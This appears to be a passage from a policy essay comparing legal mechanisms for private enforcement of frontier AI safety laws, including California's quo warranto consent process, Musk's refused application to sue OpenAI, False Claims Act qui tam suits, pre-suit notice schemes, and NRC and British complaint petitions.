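*The Changing Role of the Attorney General*, an article on three modern federal attorneys-general, argues that changes in the office are a reason to reconsider the power to grant a fiat. Queensland has kept relator actions and put them into the Attorney-General Act 1999. The attorney-general must use the power impartially and in the public interest, according to *Attorney-General’s Fiat*, a factsheet from the Queensland legal service LawRight.

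### California's leave to sue

California's procedure descends from quo warranto ("by what authority"), a writ by which English monarchs made subjects prove their right to an office or privilege. Section 803 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure lets the attorney general sue anyone who unlawfully holds a public office, or a corporation that unlawfully exercises a franchise (a privilege granted by the government). A private person, called a relator, can bring the same suit with the attorney general's consent, and relators bring most of these cases.

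*Quo Warranto*, a public guide from the California Attorney General's Office, sets out the steps for getting consent to sue. The applicant's lawyer prepares the proposed complaint, a sworn statement of facts and a legal argument, and serves them on the proposed defendant, who has 15 to 20 days to respond. The applicant then has 10 days to reply. The office decides whether to allow the suit based on these written submissions. Neither side can demand documents from the other at this stage, though the office may ask either of them for more information.

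If the office grants leave, the relator makes any changes to the complaint that the attorney general wants and files it in the superior court. The attorney general supervises the case from then on, and can take it over, drop it or forbid an appeal. The relator also posts a $500 bond to protect the state against the costs of losing, according to an older manual from the California Attorney General's Office, also titled *Quo Warranto* (1990).

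A winning relator gets little money. The court removes the defendant from office, makes the defendant pay costs, and may add a fine of up to $5,000, which goes to the state. Only a relator with a claim to the office can collect damages. A relator therefore has little to gain from a weak suit. The relator also can't credibly threaten a long, expensive fight, because the attorney general can end the case at any time.

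The 1990 manual also requires applicants to swear to the facts from direct evidence, in enough detail that a false statement could lead to a perjury charge. That is manageable when the question is whether a council member also sits on a school board, but it would be harder for someone outside an AI company. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the Midas Project could have sworn to the wording of OpenAI's safety framework, but not to which safeguards the company was running.

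The office grants leave only if it finds that quo warranto is the proper remedy, that the applicant has raised a substantial question of law or fact, and that a court ruling would serve the public interest. According to the manual, the office does not examine which side is likely to win, but it also expects applicants to show "a substantial likelihood of success". These statements are hard to reconcile, and together they let the office refuse a case because it disagrees with the applicant's reading of the law.

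That is more or less what happened in Glendale, a city near Los Angeles. In April 2013 its council filled a vacancy by appointing Frank Quintero, whose term on the council had just ended. The city charter barred former members from "any compensated city office or city employment" for two years. Two residents applied to Attorney General Kamala Harris for leave to sue. She refused, because the ballot materials suggested that voters had wanted to stop former members from using their influence to get city jobs, and had not been thinking about elective office. She accepted that the residents' question was debatable, but did not think it was substantial.

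The residents complained that Harris had decided the issue they wanted a court to decide. The California Court of Appeal upheld her refusal in *Rando v. Harris* (2014). It reasoned that Harris could not judge whether a question was substantial without looking at the merits. It applied a rule from 1907, under which a judge can overturn a refusal only if it is an "extreme and clearly indefensible" abuse of discretion. Quintero's appointment was due to end before the court ruled in August 2014, so a win would have come too late to remove him.

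According to the 1990 manual, no California court had ever forced an attorney general to grant leave. An appeals court suggested in 1985 that judges should look harder at a refusal when the applicant has a personal right at stake, and ask whether it was "arbitrary, capricious, or unreasonable". The attorney general's office rejects that view, arguing that a relator always sues for the public. California's rule is therefore only slightly less strict than England's.

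How often the office grants leave to sue is hard to establish. Of seven published opinions with file numbers from 2017 or later, five granted leave and two refused it. One of the five allowed a suit against a council member who had allegedly missed every regular meeting for 60 days. Bonta and Nolan (2021) allowed a suit against a county school-board member who had also joined a city council, and Bonta and Kentfield (2023) allowed a suit against nine directors of a water district. Welindt (2026) granted leave to the San Diego police union, and Bonta and Welindt (2026) allowed residents and officials of Kings County to sue four city council members.

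Becerra and Medeiros (2018) refused consent to a man who objected to a county supervisor's use of her married name on election papers. Bonta and Lee (2024) refused it to a nonprofit called Government Watchdogs, finding no substantial doubt that the person it wanted to sue had the right to sit on a conservation district's board.

These seven are not the whole record, and the grant rate among published opinions is probably higher than the overall rate. Since 1963 the office has published only the decisions it considers useful as precedent and sent the rest as letters. Hopeless applications probably tend to get letters. One such letter refused a prisoner who wanted to invalidate his conviction because, he claimed, his judge had not filed an oath of office. The trial court in *Charles A. Rogers v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County, et al* upheld that refusal under the 1907 rule. The office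 also refused Musk by letter.

### Musk's application to sue OpenAI

California's attorney general can also grant relator status to someone who wants to enforce a charitable trust, the duty to use a charity's assets for its stated purpose. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. He later left and started a competitor, xAI, and in 2024 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for straying from the founding mission. By then OpenAI was planning to end its nonprofit board's control of the business. In February 2025 Musk bid $97.4 billion for the company, which OpenAI rejected. According to Engadget's *Court denies Elon Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's for-profit transformation*, the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to order an immediate halt to the change but sped up the trial.

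Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who works at one of his companies, asked Attorney General Rob Bonta for relator status, which would have let them argue a breach of charitable trust on behalf of the people of California. Bonta's office refused on April 14, 2025, and OpenAI's lawyers filed the decision with the federal court the next day in *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

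MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes the refusal letter by Supervising Deputy Attorney General Caitlin Noble. She wrote that the request did not serve the overall public interest of Californians, and that the applicants had not explained how their suit would affect any "wealthy tech executives" besides themselves. Her main concern was that it appeared "Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use", whereas a relator generally "has no personal stake in the relief sought".

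Musk's lawyer replied the next day that the office had misunderstood the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was. The lawyer also pointed out that labor and charitable groups and former OpenAI employees opposed the restructuring, as Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. The first point is a partial answer at best, because even if Musk did not want to own OpenAI, he owned a company that would gain if OpenAI struggled to raise money. OpenAI said it had to complete the restructuring by the end of the year to secure a $40 billion funding round. The second point is better, since a public wrong is still public when a competitor complains about it, but it supports letting one of those other groups sue instead.

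Musk's lawyers told Gonzalez Rogers that the refusal was "not yet final" and that they might ask a state court to review it, according to Harrison's *Musk may challenge California on any decision not to join suit* (2025). They argue that the decision "prevents due representation of the People's interest" (MLex, *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice*, 2025). Bonta's office declined to reconsider. Noble wrote that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration" and that she was replying only "as a courtesy", MLex reported in June (*Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*, 2025).

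The objection to private motives predates Noble. An older opinion from the California Attorney General's Office quotes a 1923 court ruling that the attorney general should not sue to redress a grievance that is "altogether private". In 1997 the office refused permission to sue in a dispute between two factions of a private corporation.

The attorney general's office does sometimes grant leave to applicants with something to gain. In 2026 it let the San Diego police union argue that the city had to restore benefits coverage that a ballot measure had taken away, although the union's members had an obvious interest in the outcome. The union wanted only what a favorable ruling would give it, whereas Noble suspected that Musk wanted the charity's assets, which a suit to protect a charity should not give to anyone.

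A strict version of Noble's rule would leave few applicants. A relator has to pay lawyers, gets no reward and must accept the attorney general's control. The applicants most willing to do that usually have a private reason, and those without one tend to be nonprofits and unions with limited budgets.

The consent requirement screened out a rival quickly and cheaply in this case. The office decided from the written filings, and OpenAI did not have to hand over internal documents to defend itself against a claim in the people's name. But Noble had an easy case, because Musk had applied under his own name two months after a public bid. If a competitor quietly paid a nonprofit to apply, the office would have to find out who was funding the nonprofit.

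The refusal also did not end the litigation, because Musk's personal claims still went to trial in 2026. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public (2026) reports. A consent requirement can keep a rival from suing on the public's behalf without stopping it from bringing its own private claims.

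For the same reason, the case is little evidence of how the office would treat a deserving applicant. The jury did not reach the merits of Musk's complaint, so no one knows whether Noble kept out a good claim. Nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations without Musk's conflict of interest instead petitioned Bonta on April 9, 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* asked him to file suit himself. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) replied that the April petition "advances serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

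Bonta did not sue at that point, but his office was investigating OpenAI. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, October 2025), he reported that a year and a half of investigation and negotiation had secured concessions on the use of charitable assets and on safety, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California. The investigation was therefore about a year old when Noble turned Musk down, and a relator's suit might have disrupted the talks.

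Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called the outcome a "hastily arranged deal" in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The deal took eighteen months to work out, but people outside the negotiations could not easily tell whether a lawsuit would have won more. In April 2026, OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

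### How consent fails, and some repairs

An attorney general can defeat a good application by not answering it. California sets deadlines for the applicant and the defendant but none for the attorney general's office. The San Diego police union's application has a 2024 file number and got its answer in April 2026, so the union waited at least fifteen months. England has similar delays. In *Campbell*, the family of a man who died in the September 11 attacks applied in August 2021 for the attorney general's authority to ask the High Court for a new inquest, and was refused in June 2023. The government withdrew the refusal after the family's lawyer threatened a court challenge, then refused again in January 2024. The family's theory that explosives had brought down the building was poor, but a good application might have waited just as long. An answer after two years would be useless if the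 complaint were that a company was about to release a model without a promised safeguard.

A deadline would help, but its effect depends on what happens when the office misses it. Suppose again that 20 of 100 proposed suits are strong, and that the office approves nine in ten strong suits and one in ten weak ones, but has time to read only half of the applications. If silence counts as consent, 19 strong suits and 44 weak ones go ahead. If silence counts as refusal, 9 strong suits and 4 weak ones do. The first rule gives a busy office a reason to hire more lawyers, but it exposes companies to many weak suits in the meantime. The second lets an attorney general block a suit by ignoring the application, unless the applicant can then go to a judge.

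California already allows provisional leave to sue in emergencies. The applicant files the complaint immediately, typically because a legal time limit is about to expire, then takes no further step until the attorney general's office decides whether to consent. This protects the claim but does not stop the defendant from going ahead with the disputed conduct in the meantime.

Political refusals are harder to fix. An English attorney general answers to Parliament, while a California attorney general answers directly to voters, who will rarely hear about a refused application. California law has two ways around the attorney general's discretion, though neither is open to ordinary applicants. The governor can direct the attorney general to bring a quo warranto suit. Since 1937, local governments have also been able to sue without consent over the kinds of franchises they grant, because legislators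 thought local governments would respond better to local problems. A frontier AI law could similarly let a second official consent to private suits. That would help if the first official were captured or short of staff, but it would help less if both depended on the same party or donors.

Requiring written reasons would be the easiest improvement. Silkin did not have to explain himself to a court, and California's office publishes only some of its reasoning. Harris's opinion gave the Glendale residents something specific to challenge, even though they lost. Noble's letter let Musk's lawyer answer the point about the bid, and it showed the public that the office refused because of who was applying, not because it had found that OpenAI had done nothing wrong. But written reasons do little if judges overturn only indefensible refusals. They would matter more under the 1985 standard, because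 an office would have to show that its refusal was reasonable. The law could also require applicants to disclose who is paying for the suit, which would make it harder for a rival to secretly fund one through a nonprofit.

None of these changes would help an applicant with a sound case who cannot get the office to read it in time. Qui tam laws avoid that problem by letting the private person file first.

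## Private suits the government can take over or dismiss

The False Claims Act, a federal law from the Civil War, punishes people who knowingly cheat the United States government out of money. Anyone who knows of such a fraud can sue in the government's name without asking permission. Officials then decide whether to take over the case, leave it to the person who sued (the relator), or end it. Relators have filed 18,253 of these qui tam suits since October 1986, when Congress increased their rewards, according to the Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics*.

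### From sealed complaint to reward

A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each violation. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, summarized the procedure in a September 2026 opinion, reprinted in Law.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026). The relator files the complaint under seal, hidden from the public and the defendant, and gives the government a copy. The complaint stays sealed for at least 60 days while the Justice Department investigates. Under *31 U.S. Code § 3730* (Legal Information Institute, 2018), the 60 days start when the department has both the complaint and the relator's evidence, and a court can extend them for good cause. The defendant has 20 days to respond after the court unseals the complaint and the relator serves it.

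Because the complaint is sealed, an employee with documents can start a case before the company knows about it, which is useful when a breach leaves no trace outside the company. The seal also delays the publicity and the cost of answering the complaint, which give a weak suit much of its settlement value. Under California's leave-to-sue procedure, by contrast, the proposed defendant learns of the suit before anyone files it.

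If the department joins the case, it takes primary responsibility. If it declines, the relator may continue alone in the government's name, though the department can still step in later for good cause. A relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds when the government joins and 25 to 30 percent when it does not, plus reasonable legal fees and expenses, according to the National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025). The extra share for proceeding alone is small compared with the cost of a long fraud case, so relators have good reason to bring cases that the government will want to join.

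Other rules limit abuse. Nobody can file a qui tam suit over a fraud the government is already suing over, or one already covered by another relator's pending suit. A court must normally dismiss a suit based on allegations that are already public through channels listed in the statute, including the news media, unless the relator is an original source of the information or the government opposes dismissal. A relator can drop a suit only with written consent from the court and the attorney general, which addresses Landes and Posner's worry that a defendant could quietly buy off the plaintiff.

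The rule on public allegations would greatly affect watchdog groups. The Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's own documents and public statements, so a similar rule in an AI law might well have blocked it. An OpenAI employee who had seen the unpublished test results would have had a much better chance of getting past such a rule.

### Ending a suit over the relator's objection

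The government can also ask the court to dismiss a qui tam suit over the relator's objection, but the relator is entitled to notice and a chance to be heard. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court decided how closely a judge should examine the government's reasons. Jesse Polansky, a doctor, had accused a consulting firm of helping hospitals overbill Medicare. The government declined to join and let him litigate for years. It then asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the burden of the litigation outweighed its likely recovery.

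The justices held that the government can dismiss a private plaintiff's (relator's) suit even after declining to take it over, provided that it intervenes first. Judges should apply the ordinary rule for a plaintiff who drops a case, give the government's view "substantial deference" and grant dismissal in "all but the most exceptional cases". A relator who starts a case therefore has no secure right to finish it.

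In *United States of America, ex rel, Brook Jackson v. United States*, federal appeals judge Willett (2026) applied *Polansky* to a suit that resembles a dispute over AI safety testing. Ventavia, a contractor that ran three sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial, hired Brook Jackson in September 2020. She told her supervisors that the sites were departing from the trial protocol and recommended pausing enrollment. About two weeks after she started, she reported her concerns to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Ventavia fired her the same day. Jackson sued on the government's behalf in January 2021. She later alleged that Pfizer had given the FDA fabricated or manipulated data, that the agency would not otherwise have authorized the vaccine, and that the government had bought doses as a result.

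The government initially declined to join Jackson's suit. After a district judge dismissed her claims but let her amend them, the government intervened and asked the judge to end the case. It argued that her claims lacked merit, rested on "misinformation", conflicted with public-health policy and would force federal agencies to spend a lot of time producing evidence. The judge agreed, and the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the dismissal in November 2026.

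Jackson's claims may have been weak enough to justify dismissal by themselves. But the government was hardly a neutral judge of them, since its own regulator had authorized the vaccine and it had agreed to buy 100 million doses. A state attorney general could face a similar conflict over a frontier developer. California's budget, for instance, depends heavily on AI investment, and a suit could threaten that budget by delaying a major release.

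The Justice Department doesn't count dismissals in its annual table, so it is hard to tell how often the government uses its power to dismiss. The department rarely used the power until January 2018, when Michael Granston, who headed its civil fraud section, sent its lawyers a memo encouraging them to consider dismissal. The reasons he gave included a lack of merit, interference with an agency's policies and the cost to the government.

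In his 2013 article *Agencies as Litigation Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar David Freeman Engstrom examined whether agencies in other fields should have a similar power to review private suits one at a time, blocking bad ones and helping good ones. Stephenson's proposal would instead have an agency decide in advance which kinds of violation private persons may sue over. Case-by-case review can be more precise because the agency sees the evidence before it decides, but it takes staff time for every filing, which an understaffed enforcer may not have.

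### Are declined cases weak?

The government's decision to join is a rough signal of quality, so the fate of the cases it declines shows whether private plaintiffs add anything. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, relators filed 1,297 suits, 32 percent more than the year before, as Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) notes. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* attributes more than $5.3 billion of that year's total to qui tam cases. The department's statistics separate the cases it joined or otherwise pursued from the ones it declined:

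| Fiscal year | Qui tam suits filed | Settlements and judgments, joined cases | Settlements and judgments, declined cases | Declined cases' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 598 | $1.21 billion | $0.48 billion | 28% |
| 2022 | 660 | $0.81 billion | $1.20 billion | 60% |
| 2023 | 712 | $2.03 billion | $0.50 billion | 20% |
| 2024 | 980 | $2.32 billion | $0.31 billion | 12% |
| 2025 | 1,297 | $3.05 billion | $2.29 billion | 43% |

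These totals include court judgments that defendants have not yet paid. TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* explains that two judgments now on appeal account for most of the 2025 figure for declined cases: $1.6 billion against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, and $290 million against CVS Caremark. Without them, declined cases would make up about 11 percent of the year's qui tam total. TAF Coalition advocates for whistleblowers and champions declined cases, so it had no reason to play down the figure.

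Even so, declined cases' share of all qui tam money rose from less than 4 percent between October 1986 and September 2014 to 23 percent between October 2014 and September 2025. The later share is still about 19 percent if the 2025 figures are left out because of the appeals.

The statistics don't show that the government has been declining better cases. Law firms that represent relators may have become richer and more willing to pay for a trial, or the department may have had too few lawyers for the growing number of filings. The statistics also don't give how many suits the government joined or how many recovered anything, so we can't use them to calculate a success rate for joined or declined suits.

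A shortage of staff could leave more strong suits among the declined cases. Suppose again that 20 of 100 suits are strong and that officials join nine in ten of the strong suits they read and one in ten of the weak ones. If they read all 100, they decline 74, of which only 2 are strong. If they have time to read only half and decline the rest by default, they decline 87, of which 11 are strong. The overworked office leaves more than five times as many strong suits to relators, even though its officials judge the suits they read equally well.

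Government support can also improve a suit by adding federal investigators and a plaintiff that many defendants want to keep as a customer. A company may therefore settle a joined case that it would have fought against the relator alone, so a low recovery in a declined case is weak evidence that the claim was bad.

The Janssen case shows that a claim the government declined can persuade a jury, though the company is still contesting the result. Many declined cases are probably weak, but together they have produced $7.9 billion since 1986, including money the government would otherwise have missed. An AI law should therefore not end a suit just because the government declines to join it, especially if the attorney general's office has only a few people who can read a safety evaluation.

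### Relators who work from public data

The rewards have also changed who files. Relators were traditionally insiders, such as billing clerks or engineers. The Justice Department now attributes much of the rise in filings to data miners, people and companies that search public government data for signs of fraud. Data miners have brought more than 45 percent of qui tam complaints since fiscal year 2024, according to King & Spalding's *DOJ Announces New Initiative to Prioritize Working with Certain Data Miner Relators*. Suits outside health care and defense rose from 324 in 2023 to 798 in 2025, according to the department.

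In April 2026 the Justice Department invited data miners to explain their methods to its lawyers, and promised to give priority to those who research their cases carefully before filing. The meetings are optional, according to the department's *Civil Division Announces FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints*. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* (2026) suggests that the department might use its power to dismiss suits by data miners who ignore its guidance on careful analysis.

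A reward in a frontier AI law could attract similar people. Safety frameworks and the safety reports that accompany new models are public, so anyone could use software to compare them and sue over every apparent mismatch. Some of those suits might expose real breaches, but the burden would fall on a handful of companies. A rule that allows one relator per violation would not stop ten relators from suing over ten different sentences in the same framework. A filing fee or a requirement to submit non-public evidence would deter such suits, though the evidence requirement would also exclude groups like the Midas Project.

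### Why a relator needs no injury

Defendants have argued that a relator usually lacks the concrete injury federal courts require, but the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* reports that courts have generally rejected this argument. The leading case is *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000), in which Jonathan Stevens alleged that the agency, his former employer, had overstated the time its employees spent on federally funded projects.

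The Supreme Court held that the prospect of a reward did not by itself give Stevens standing, since someone who bets on a lawsuit also stands to gain from the result. It found standing because the False Claims Act in effect transfers part of the government's claim for damages to the relator. The relator can rely on the government's injury, much as someone who buys a debt can sue the debtor. Stevens still lost, because the Court held that the Act does not let relators sue a state.

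The Court recognized that fraud injures the government both by taking its money and by breaking its laws, but it described the transferred claim as the one for damages. A breach of a safety framework usually causes the government no financial loss, so a relator would have to rely on the state's interest in having its laws obeyed. After *Stevens*, it is still debatable whether a legislature can transfer that interest alone. Relators under a state AI law could avoid the question by suing in a state court with looser standing rules.

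### The constitutional challenge

Critics of qui tam suits also argue that private persons should not exercise the government's power to enforce the law. In September 2024 a Florida federal judge, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, became the first to hold the qui tam provisions unconstitutional. Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, had accused her employer and others of giving Medicare false diagnosis codes to get higher payments. Mizelle reasoned that Zafirov had unlawfully "appointed herself" a federal officer, because anyone who decides whom to sue for the United States and on what theory is one, and under the Constitution must be appointed by the president, a department head or a court.

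The Eleventh Circuit reversed her decision on September 1, 2026. An officer must hold a continuing position, and the court found that a relator does not. A relator's role lasts for one case, pays only if that case succeeds, and cannot pass to a successor if the relator quits. The defendants compared relators to the independent counsel, a special prosecutor whom the Supreme Court had treated as an officer even though the job was temporary. The appeals court replied that independent counsels received public pay and that a successor could take over if one resigned.

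The ruling aligned the Eleventh Circuit with the four other appeals courts that had considered the question, but the court did not decide whether relators exercise significant government authority. It sent back to Mizelle the arguments that qui tam suits give private persons the president's power and leave the president too little control over them. Minsky (2026) reports in *11th Circ. Revives Fla. Small Biz Qui Tam After Key Ruling* that in November 2026 the court also revived another qui tam case, over a program for disadvantaged small businesses.

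The Supreme Court may still take up whether the qui tam provisions are constitutional. Justice Clarence Thomas questioned them in his *Polansky* dissent, and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the Court should consider the arguments in an appropriate case. Four justices must vote to hear an appeal, and the National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* suggests that agreement among the appeals courts makes such a vote less likely. The Janssen appeal, which raises the same objections, has gone to mediation, and several Fifth Circuit judges have said they want to reconsider their court's precedent, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026).

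The more control the government keeps over a relator's suit, including the power to dismiss it, the easier it is to argue that the president is still in charge. If Congress limited that control in a federal AI law to protect relators from political interference, the law would be more vulnerable in court. State legislatures have more freedom because these parts of the Constitution govern the federal executive, though a state constitution may impose its own limits.

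### Notice before filing

A legislature can also give the public enforcer a fixed period to act before a private person files. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill that a House committee approved in 2022 but Congress never passed, would have worked this way. A person who wanted to sue a company for misusing personal data would first have notified the Federal Trade Commission and the state attorney general. The two offices would have had 60 days to say whether they would join the case. If they declined or did not respond, the person could have sued without their consent.

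The bill would also have required plaintiffs to give 45 days' written notice of the alleged violation before seeking an injunction or suing a smaller company. A company that fixed the violation in that time could have avoided the injunction. A lawyer who demanded money from a company before the enforcers' 60 days were up would have broken the law, which would have made it harder to use the notice itself as a threat.

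Under the Clean Air Act, the government can block a citizen's suit by suing first. A citizen must normally give the government and the polluter 60 days' notice, and cannot sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the violation in court. The diligence requirement is meant to stop an agency from protecting a polluter by filing a token case, but it means a judge has to decide how hard the government is trying.

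The nearest state precedent for penalties is California's Private Attorneys General Act of 2004. It lets workers sue employers for labor-law penalties that otherwise only the state could collect. The worker notifies the state's labor agency and the employer, and can generally sue if the agency has not said within 65 days that it will investigate. The state keeps most of any penalty. Unlike a relator under the False Claims Act, the worker must have personally suffered a violation.

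Notice periods require less work from the state than a consent requirement, because a suit can proceed even if the office does nothing, though the office then gives up its chance to control the suit at the outset. That is a good default if the office is short of staff but a poor one if most proposed suits are weak. Sixty days may also be too long for a frontier model, because most of the danger could come within the notice period once a company has released a model without a promised safeguard. A law would therefore need an exception for emergencies.

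A right to cure would let a developer fix some breaches of its safety framework, for example by publishing a missing document or by running a skipped test, provided that the test showed no problem. The developer could not cure a false statement that customers had already relied on. Because SB 53 lets developers amend their frameworks, a carelessly written cure clause could also let a developer fix a violation by deleting the promise it broke. The clause would have to require the developer to fulfill the promise before amending the framework.

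### What a safety law would have to give the relator

A frontier developer can already face a qui tam suit if it sells to the government. The Justice Department says it has pursued contractors who knowingly violate their cybersecurity requirements. If a company won a federal contract by falsely promising to follow its safety framework, an employee could bring a similar claim. All three states with frontier AI laws also have false claims acts. But the relator would have to show that the company knew the promise was false and that it mattered to the government's decision to pay. Jackson had the same difficulty, because she had to turn a complaint about how Ventavia ran a clinical trial into a claim about the government's vaccine purchases.

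Most breaches of a safety framework involve no public money, so there is no government loss to triple and no recovery to share. A qui tam provision in SB 53 would have to give the relator part of the civil penalty instead. That penalty is capped at $1 million per violation, so at the False Claims Act's rates, a relator who sued without the government would get at most $300,000 per violation. The state could also let a court order the company to pay a winning relator's legal fees, but that may not be enough to make a suit worthwhile either.

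Suppose a trial over a safety evaluation costs the relator's lawyers $1 million in work, and they have an even chance of winning. If they win, the company pays their fees and the relator gets a share of the penalty; if they lose, they get nothing. The relator's side breaks even only if the share is $1 million, which is the entire maximum penalty for one violation. A 30 percent share, or $300,000, would leave it with an average loss of $350,000. An employee would also risk a salary and perhaps company stock worth far more than $300,000.

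The legislature could make suits more attractive by raising the penalty. The first version of New York's bill, which tied penalties to computing costs, would have allowed larger rewards. But a reward big enough to attract a well-paid engineer would also attract data miners, and the legislature would have to rely more on the attorney general to dismiss weak suits. Giving a smaller share to relators who use only public information would reduce that problem.

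Alternatively, the law could let the relator ask for an injunction on the state's behalf, for example to make a developer run a test it had promised. SB 53 does not give the attorney general that power, so the legislature would have to give it to the state before extending it to relators. A relator would also get no money from an injunction, so the likely plaintiffs would be nonprofits and employees with a strong sense of duty.

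A relator who went ahead alone would also need evidence. Under the False Claims Act, the government is the victim of the fraud and has its own records of what it paid. Under an AI law, the attorney general may have incident reports and audit findings that the public cannot see, and a relator without the attorney general's support could lose access to them. For declined cases to have a real chance, the law would have to let a judge share those records with the relator under seal. Few legislatures would readily agree to that, because the records could also help an attacker.

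## Petitions the enforcer must answer with reasons

A petition system gives outsiders a right to an answer instead of a right to sue. Anyone, or in some systems any organization that meets set criteria, may ask the enforcer to act against a company. The enforcer must answer with a decision and reasons, usually by a deadline. In the simplest version, that answer is final and courts cannot review it.

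Petitioners under such a system do not have to show injury, need very little money, and never see the company's secrets, but they give up all control over the case. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how enforcers answer petitions in practice.

### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear power plants in the United States. Under section 2.206 of its regulations, any person may ask it to modify, suspend or revoke a license, or to take other enforcement action. Petitioners must state the facts behind their request, but they don't have to live near the plant or show that it has harmed them. The comparison with frontier AI is close because the NRC oversees a small number of companies that handle a hazardous technology, and the public often cannot see the best evidence about a plant because publishing it would help a saboteur.

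According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017), a staff member should contact the petitioner within a week, and a review board of managers and technical staff should meet within two weeks. The board recommends whether to accept the petition. If the agency accepts it, the director of the responsible office has 120 days from the acknowledgment letter to issue a proposed decision. After taking comments, the director has 45 days to issue a final decision, which the commissioners may review. Even on schedule, a petitioner waits more than five months for a final decision on an accepted petition. Federal courts generally leave refusals to the agency's discretion.

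Petitioners to the NRC can at least track their petitions. The agency posts its *Status Reports of 2.206 Petitions* every quarter, leaving out sensitive cases. In July 2025, the NRC's *2.206 Petition Documents* listed an open petition from three groups about Diablo Canyon, California's only operating nuclear plant. Someone who writes to California's attorney general about a breach of SB 53 has no comparable way to track the complaint.

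The outcomes are much less encouraging. The Inspector General's auditors found that the NRC had issued no orders in response to the 38 petitions they gathered from fiscal years 2013 to 2016. According to *Memorandum and Order*, a ruling in an NRC case, the agency's staff reviewed 387 director's decisions and found only two petitions that the agency had granted in whole. The staff said it had taken some action on others, but the ruling calls that action "patently not substantive" in many instances, if not most. One of the two full grants concerned antitrust conditions in Diablo Canyon's licenses, and the ruling did not consider that relief substantive either.

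These figures could mean that the NRC ignored good petitions or that it reasonably turned down bad ones. Petitioners often ask for something drastic, such as closing a plant, and the NRC's own inspectors may have already dealt with the problem. Four years is also a short period. Even if 5 percent of petitions deserved an order and got one, the agency would have about a one in seven chance of issuing none in response to 38 petitions.

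The audit doesn't settle the question, because the auditors checked the process and did not reconsider the refusals. They found that the staff followed the agency's guidance but had trouble applying it. For instance, staff could reject a petition if a "proceeding" was already under way, but nobody had clearly defined the word. Some petitioners complained of bias, since the people reviewing a petition could have made the decision it challenged. A state attorney general might have a similar conflict if the office had informally told a developer that it accepted the company's reading of its safety framework, and then had to answer a petition challenging that reading.

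The workload seems manageable. Some NRC staff said they had spent more than 150 hours on a single petition. At about ten petitions a year, that would come to 1,500 hours, less than one full-time job. The true figure is probably higher because several people work on each petition. The auditors found that the NRC did not know the total.

### British super-complaints

Britain lets fewer people file petitions, but those petitions have achieved more. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, consumer organizations designated by the government, such as Which? and Citizens Advice, can send a "super-complaint" to the competition authority (the Office of Fair Trading until 2014, now the Competition and Markets Authority). The complaint must argue that a feature of a market appears to be significantly harming consumers. Within 90 days, the authority must publish a response explaining what it will do, if anything,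 and why.

Citizens Advice used this power in September 2005 to complain about payment protection insurance. Lenders sold it alongside loans, often to people who could never have made a claim. The Office of Fair Trading studied the market and referred it to the Competition Commission, which in 2011 ordered lenders to stop selling the insurance at the same time as the loan. In 2011 Which? complained about the fees that airlines and other companies charged for paying by card. The Office of Fair Trading largely agreed, and a legal ban on excessive surcharges took effect in 2013.

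Other super-complaints failed. In 2009 the Campaign for Real Ale, a beer drinkers' group, objected to contracts that require pub tenants to buy beer from their landlord. The Office of Fair Trading found no competition problem that was significantly harming consumers. The group challenged the decision before a specialist tribunal, and the office consulted again but reached the same conclusion in 2010.

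These results are better than the NRC's partly because the complainants ask for less. They usually ask an authority to look into a market, and 90 days is enough to decide whether to do so. Because a super-complaint concerns a whole market, the authority can agree with it without accusing any company of breaking the law. The designated organizations have research staff and a reputation to protect, so they file rarely and prepare well. A petition under SB 53 would normally accuse one company of one breach, which is closer to what nuclear petitioners do. The authority might have investigated some of these markets anyway, but the 90-day deadline at least made it decide.

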